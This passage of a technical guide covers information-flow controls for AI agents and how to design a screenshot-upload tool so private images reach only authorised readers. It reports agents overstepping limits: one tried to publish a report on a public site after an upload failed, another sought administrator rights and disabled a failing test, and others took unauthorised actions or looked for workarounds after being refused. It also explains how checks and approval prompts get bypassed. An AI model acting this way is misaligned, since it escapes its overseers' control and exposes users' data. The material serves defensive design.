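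| SAMOS | Tools | The tool's developer or an administrator | Not measured |

These comparisons arguably favour the unprotected agents. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that a real product without such rules would ask the user to approve every consequential action, whereas the benchmarks let the unprotected agent act without asking. In their tests with o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing any approval, and FIDES finished 50.1%.

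### Missing and wrong labels

The two rules guarantee that content reaches only authorised readers if the labels are correct, the host knows who can see each destination now and later, every route out passes the check, and any exception is deliberate.

Correct labels are hard to assign. FIDES labels an email as readable by its sender and recipients, but a recipient's address may belong to a mailing list with hundreds of members. For the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That was a reasonable way to test the checks, but a company doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face. The zero successful attacks therefore show that FIDES works when the labels are right, but not how often they would be right in practice.

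Designers usually make their systems restrict access to data that has no label. GAAP treats every tool result as private unless somebody has described the tool as returning public data. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies the rules to the text commands that an agent runs on a computer, and can treat an unlabelled file as readable only by the user. It also saves a label with each file the agent writes, so a summary of Ana's log keeps its restrictions if a later session opens it.

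Strict defaults don't help when a label exists but is wrong. If a shopping tool's description incorrectly states that the shop never returns the user's address, GAAP stops checking the shop's replies for the address. Stanley and colleagues hope that volunteers will publish and audit these descriptions, as they do with security software.

A label can also be too coarse. Flowsh gives each website a single label, so GitHub's public and private repositories get the same one. Kim and colleagues suggest taking finer labels from the site itself. GitHub's reader labels and the proposed sensitivity annotations could supply these.

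### Audiences that change after the check

The second rule compares the label with the audience when the agent sends the message. If Chloe joins Ana and Ben's channel a week later and can read its history, she will see the summary, even though the check was correct at the time.

Myers and Liskov avoid this problem by giving each output channel a fixed label and treating channel creation as a sensitive operation. This works inside a system that controls its own channels, but not for a GitHub repository, whose owner can make it public at any time without consulting the agent's host.

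GAAP's saved permissions can also become outdated. If a user has allowed a colleague's address to receive her sales figures, the permission remains after the colleague moves to a competitor but keeps the address. The user can revoke it, but only if she remembers that it exists. Looking up the current readers before each call, as GitHub's labels require, catches changes that have already happened, but no check made before sending can catch later ones.

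### Routes around the check

An agent can also disclose content through an unchecked route, such as its own reply. By default, FIDES doesn't check what the agent writes to the user. That is sensible in a private chat, but in the channel where Tom asked about late salaries, the content leaked through the reply. Costa and colleagues note that a host can also check replies, and *SPA* (2026) does so by treating the user's display as a destination with its own policy.

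The model company is another recipient. FIDES assumes that no adversary can see what the host sends to the model. GAAP treats the model company as an outside party and requires the user's permission before showing it a private file. But GAAP can't protect anything she types into her request. To keep her age private, for example, she has to write "given my age" and let the program look up the number.

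Commands are harder to control than ordinary tools because a short command can start other programs that read files and contact websites. Flowsh runs each command in a closed environment, records the files it opens and sends its web traffic through a proxy that applies the second rule. When a command finishes, Flowsh also ends every program the command started, so that no unmonitored route remains. In a test, 21 of 267 runs of programming tasks failed because they needed a program to keep running in the background.

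An agent can leak information without copying any text. Suppose it reads a patient's test result and books an appointment with a cancer specialist only if the result is positive. The clinic can infer the result from the booking, even if the request contains nothing from the file. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing it would mean banning almost every outside call after an agent had read anything confidential, and that the designers of web browsers and other systems accept the same limit. Myers and Liskov likewise exclude information that leaks through timing. For CaMeL, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a simpler language, because features such as exceptions make it hard to tell what a program could reveal.

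### Releasing content on purpose

Ana may want Chloe to know why the program crashes, even though Chloe can't read the log. Letting more people read content than its label allows is called *declassification*. The rules would be unusable without it, but they need to specify who may do it.

Myers and Liskov let the content's *owners* decide who may read it. Each owner keeps a separate list of permitted readers, and only people on every list may read the content. Suppose Ana owns the log and Chloe owns the source code. Ana can add Chloe to the log's readers, and the summary can then go in the pull request. Ana and Chloe would both have to agree to make the summary public. Ben can read both files, but only their owners can release them.

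This also works between parties who don't trust each other. In Myers and Liskov's example, medical researchers analyse patients' records with an outside firm's statistics package. The result draws on both the records and the firm's own database, so at first only the firm may read it. The firm then releases the result to the researchers without releasing its database.

Recent agent systems often use a simpler exception. Those of Kolluri et al. and Kim et al. let an agent send private data to anyone as long as the agent has read only trusted text. Costa et al. justify this kind of exception by assuming that a release is intentional if no untrusted text could have influenced it.

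That assumption is reasonable when the only danger is an attacker, but it fails for accidents. The agents in PixelLeak, for example, had probably read nothing that these systems would label untrusted, so the exception would have let them publish the screenshots. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that removing the exception would also catch a model's own mistakes, but lead to more approval requests.

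A host can also release a small, fixed amount of information. In FIDES, a quarantined model can read a private document and answer a question with only "yes" or "no", and a policy may allow that answer out while blocking free text. Costa and colleagues did not use this feature in their tests. A designer who adopted it would need to limit the number of questions, because each answer reveals a little more information, as does each choice an agent makes among approved web addresses.

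### Labels that keep tightening

Under the first rule, reading more can only reduce the number of people an agent may write to. If Ana's agent then reads a note that only she may see, it can no longer send Ben anything, not even a comment on code he wrote. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term *label creep* for restrictions that come from inputs that did not contribute to the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that cautious labels can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work.

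Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with a current model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 office tasks, running each three times. When nobody was available to approve exceptions, the agent completed 58.8% of the runs with Flowsh and 94.1% without protection. With Flowsh, it completed only 6 of the 27 runs that combined confidential data with untrusted text, but all 24 of the others. Many ordinary jobs combine confidential data and untrusted text, such as answering a stranger's email using a private calendar.

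One remedy is to keep restricted text out of the conversation until the agent needs it, as FIDES does by storing it in variables. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, also shows the model the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why it needs it and list the calls it will make next. This raised the share of AgentDojo tasks that o3-mini completed without approval from 50.1% to 59.1%.

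Another remedy is to estimate which inputs actually affected the output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* does this. It removed significantly more label creep than six of the seven methods it was compared with, and it blocked all 34 attack calls. But the estimate can be wrong. It kept the labels of almost all the inputs involved in attacks, so a host that relies on it gets probable rather than guaranteed protection.

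The remaining option is to ask the user for approval. When Flowsh could do this, its completion rate rose to 88.2%, with 1.2 requests per completed task. An agent that asked about everything it couldn't show to be safe made 6.7 requests per completed task. Kolluri and colleagues prefer to ask about each call rather than let the user declassify a whole document, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

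The tests of Flowsh assumed an ideal approver, who rejected every call that an attacker had influenced and accepted the rest. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that people approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Asking users less often should help, but Kim and colleagues have not yet tested whether Flowsh's requests lead people to make better decisions.

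## How to design a tool so that its audience is known

A host can compare a reader label with an audience only if it knows the audience, and the tool's designer is usually in the best position to work that out. Suppose a company called Acme wants its coding agents to attach screenshots to pull requests in `acme/billing`, a private repository. Its first version of the tool looks like this to the model:

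```json
{
  "name": "upload_screenshot",
  "description": "Uploads an image and returns a link to use in a pull request.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

A successful call returns an address and nothing else:

```json
{ "url": "https://images.example/x7kq2.png" }
```

Anyone who has the address can open the image, but the agent can't learn that from the description or the result. The tool couldn't restrict the image to the right people anyway, because the call doesn't identify the pull request. Acme can redesign it in eight steps:

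1. List everyone who can see the content in the request, the side effect and the result.
2. Give the content the same audience as the place it belongs to.
3. Make sure that no default is public.
4. Put private and public actions in separate tools.
5. Return the actual audience in the result.
6. Stop with an error if there is no private route.
7. Let content expire, and let people remove it.
8. Test the link from a logged-out browser and from a second account.

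### Who sees the screenshot, and who should

| Moment | First version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The outside company that runs the tool server receives the image | Acme runs the tool server, so no outside company receives it |
| Side effect | Anyone with the link can open the image | Only people who can read the pull request can open it, after logging in |
| Result | The host and the model company receive a link that works for anyone | They receive a link that works only for those people |

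The host and the model company may already have the image, since the agent probably looked at it to check its own work, and redesigning this tool can't change that.

The natural audience for a pull request's screenshot is the people who can read the pull request. GitHub's own attachments already have this audience in private repositories. For most teams, the simplest choice is therefore the `--attach` option that GitHub (2026) added in September. It works for any agent with write access and involves no new company. In this example, though, Acme uses GitHub Enterprise Server, where the option isn't available, and keeps screenshots in its own image store. On every visit, the store checks with GitHub that the visitor can read `acme/billing`.

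A looser login check can let in people who shouldn't see an output and keep out people who should. Ellipsis' *Attach agent screenshots to pull requests* describes links that open only for logged-in members of the organisation and give everyone else a "not found" error. In a large organisation, thousands of members who can't read the repository may be able to open these links, while a contractor who can read it may be unable to open them because they aren't a member.

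The repository could also become public later, so Acme's store shows images only while the repository is private. If that changes, the store hides the images until somebody publishes them on purpose.

### A separate tool for publishing

Warp's *Screenshots and videos in pull requests* documents a real tool for the same job. Warp runs coding agents in the cloud, and a team's administrators choose one of three settings:

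- "Link only", the default, adds a link to a page that requires access to the agent's run.
- "Embed" displays the screenshots in the pull request, but publishes them at addresses that anyone can open.
- "Disabled" attaches nothing.

The default is good, and the documentation warns clearly about the second setting. But the word "Embed" describes how a picture will look without indicating who can open it. An administrator who picks it for convenience also makes that choice for all of the team's later pull requests.

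Acme's new tool, `attach_screenshot`, has no public option. Another tool, `publish_screenshot`, puts images on the open web. Acme needs two tools because hosts often treat every call to a tool alike, as they do with MCP's hints. For example, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a permission program that classifies each tool from its name, description and input format, but not from the arguments of individual calls. With two tools, an administrator can let the private one run unattended and either require approval for the public one or leave it out.

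### The redesigned tool

```json
{
  "name": "attach_screenshot",
  "description": "Links a screenshot to one pull request in a private repository. Only people who can read the pull request can open the image, after logging in. If the store can't guarantee this, the tool uploads nothing and returns an error. The store deletes the image after 30 days.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
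      "path": { "type": "string" },
      "repository": { "type": "string" },
      "pull_request": { "type": "integer" },
      "audience": { "enum": ["reviewers", "repository_readers"] }
    },
    "required": ["path", "repository", "pull_request", "audience"]
  }
}
```

On every call, the agent has to choose one of two audiences, either the people assigned to review this pull request or everyone who can read the repository. If it picks the wrong one, at worst colleagues who can already read the billing code also see a billing screen.

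A successful call now returns this:

```json
{
  "url": "https://images.acme.example/8841",
  "audience": {
    "who": "reviewers of acme/billing pull request 52",
    "people": 3,
    "login_required": true
  },
  "also_visible_to": "administrators of Acme's image store",
  "expires": "2027-01-04",
  "remove_with": "remove_screenshot"
}
```

The tool server should read the `audience` values from the store after the upload. If it copied them from the request, a fault in the store could expose the image to strangers while the result still looked correct. The agent can tell the user who the audience is, and the host can compare it with the image's reader label. A count of people is enough for most purposes and avoids sending the reviewers' names to the model company. OpenAI similarly requires plugins to return only data that is directly relevant to the request.

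### Why a missing private route is a design fault

Suppose the image store is down when the agent tries to attach a screenshot. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar incident inside the company. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

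It is reasonable to blame the agent for publishing something nobody told it to publish, but a designer can predict that a capable agent will look for another way to finish the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents by design look for alternative paths even after a user refuses permission. An agent with a command line and a GitHub login has many such paths, as PixelLeak demonstrated. The designer can remove the reason to look for them by building one private route, whereas relying on the agent's judgement requires that judgement to be good in every session.

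In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when they are blocked. They gave eight models software bugs to fix and introduced faults such as a folder that the agent could not write to. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by its fifth step that only a person could restore access. It still tried to get administrator rights and disabled the failing test, and it stopped only when it ran out of steps. When a fault required outside help, agents saw enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, but in about a third they still continued to the 80-step limit.

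The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, and told the agents when to use it. The share of runs that hit the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share with undesired requests, such as reading protected passwords, after the evidence was clear fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The tool led to a few needless handoffs, and it barely helped Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. These agents faced technical faults, not a choice between private and public storage, and most of them wasted effort without doing anything dangerous. Still, the experiment suggests that many agents will stop if they have an acceptable way to. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) also found that the same models behaved very differently in different agent programs, which it attributes partly to the tool interface.

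When Acme's store is unavailable, `attach_screenshot` therefore returns an error that gives the agent a way to finish:

```json
{
  "error": "no_private_route",
  "uploaded": false,
  "message": "The image store is unavailable. The screenshot is still at ./after.png. Do not host it elsewhere. Finish the pull request without it, and tell the user that it is not attached."
}
```

The `uploaded` field matters because some services store a file before the rest of the call fails. The message includes a request for the agent to report what is missing because agents often leave this out. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 35.7% of the handoff reports only partly described the agent's progress and what it had verified.

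OpenAI allows plugins to handle errors with either a clear message or fallback behaviour. For private content, a fallback is safe only if its audience is no wider than the original audience. gitshot's fallback is unsafe for private content because it uses a public file host.

An agent can ignore an error message, so Acme should also give its agents credentials that can't create public repositories. But without the private route, the agents would then have no way to show reviewers a screenshot, and some would probably try another website.

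### Expiry and removal

Reviewers usually need a screenshot for only a few days, so Acme's store deletes each one after 30 days. This also limits how many old images new viewers could see if the audience changed unexpectedly. A team that uses GitHub's attachments would need to check whether it can delete them on a schedule. If it can't, the tool's result should include that fact.

`remove_screenshot` has to delete the image from the store, because removing only the link from the pull request would leave the image there. Deletion is more effective when notification emails link to the image instead of including a copy. GitHub's emails from private repositories have done this since 2023, so subscribers don't automatically keep copies in their mailboxes.

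### Testing the link

The designer's own browser is a poor place to test a link, because it is probably logged in to an account with access. Acme should try the exact address from the tool result under several conditions:

| Who opens the link | Expected outcome | Mistake this would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A logged-out browser | A login page or "not found" | Anyone with the link can open the image |
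| A colleague who can't read the repository | "Not found" | The store checks only for an Acme login |
| A reviewer | The image | The private route doesn't work, so agents may look for another |
| A reviewer, after removal | "Not found" | The tool deleted only the link |

The second account should belong to a colleague because testing with an outsider's account wouldn't show that the whole company can open the image. If a pull request displays an image, the tester should also copy the image's own address from the page, because GitHub has warned that anyone who receives the address of an image behind its proxy, "directly or indirectly", may view it.

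These tests also check whether the tool reports its audience correctly. The audience it returns is only the server's claim, and trying to open the image in a stranger's browser shows whether a stranger can see it.

### What an approval prompt should name

An *approval prompt* is a message in which the host asks the user to allow a call before sending it. `attach_screenshot` doesn't need one as long as the screenshot's readers are entitled to see everything in it. `publish_screenshot` needs one because it shows the screenshot to new people.

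Many prompts give the user too little to decide on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run any code in that script. For a call that exposes content, the prompt should name the content, the destination and the audience:

> Publish after.png (shown here) in the public repository acme-dev/pr-assets? Anyone on the internet will be able to open it. You can delete it later, but not the copies that other people make.

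The last sentence follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action. The host should write the prompt from the call's arguments and the destination's current settings, not from the agent's explanation, which may be mistaken or the result of an attack. Similarly, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's messages are hidden from its automated reviewer because the agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

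### Why people click through

Recent measurements suggest that people approve most of what they see:

| Who decided | What they decided on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | Ordinary permission prompts | Approved 97% |
| Claude Code users | A plan for a task | Approved 61% |
| 1,053 paid testers | One clearly dangerous command each | Approved 86.4% |
| Participants with standing rules in Yan's study | Actions beyond what the user had requested | About 60% went ahead, mostly after approval |

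The first three rows come from Anthropic's August 2026 article. Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness by itself. The third row is stronger evidence, because testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if they were getting tired of reading the prompts.

That experiment probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic was also making the case for auto mode, the automated reviewer that replaces most of these prompts. Finally, the prompts showed commands without saying who would see the testers' data, and a prompt that named the audience might do better.

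Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative.

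### Asking often or asking rarely

The best reason to ask the user often is that they know things that aren't in any rule, such as whether a particular customer would mind a screenshot of their account appearing in a demo. Agents also overstep in ways designers don't foresee. *SNARE* (2026) found that coding agents took unauthorised extra actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks.

Yan's experiment gives this argument some support. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for types of action, such as sending information. The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than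 the group that reviewed each action, and 14.5 points fewer than the group with the automated reviewer.

The standing rules reduced the number of prompts per person from 18.0 to 10.9. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. They individually approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Asking about everything worked better here than in Anthropic's test, perhaps because 18 prompts are few enough to read, while a developer may see hundreds.

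Asking the user only rarely is reasonable if a tool has fixed limits, which still apply when the user is tired or away. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who may give refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's software caps the amount. `attach_screenshot` has the same kind of limit, so a hostile web page can't make it publish an image. But a limit covers only what its designer anticipated, and people may turn it off if it blocks too much legitimate work.

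An automated reviewer can cover some of the cases in between. Anthropic's reviewer caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers, and it now checks whether the destination of a push or pull request is public, private or trusted. But an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to the reviewer is arguably worse for someone who carefully reviews every action.

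On this evidence, a designer should use fixed limits for ordinary calls and save prompts for calls that widen an audience. If Acme's agent attaches 40 screenshots in a month and publishes one, the developer sees one prompt instead of 41 and is more likely to read it. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* similarly lets auto mode handle all his coding, but checks each review himself when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf.

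The prompt for `publish_screenshot` shouldn't offer a "don't ask again" button, because a user's answer about one image can't account for what the next one will contain. The button could also lead the tool to save private details in a settings file, as Claude Code did.
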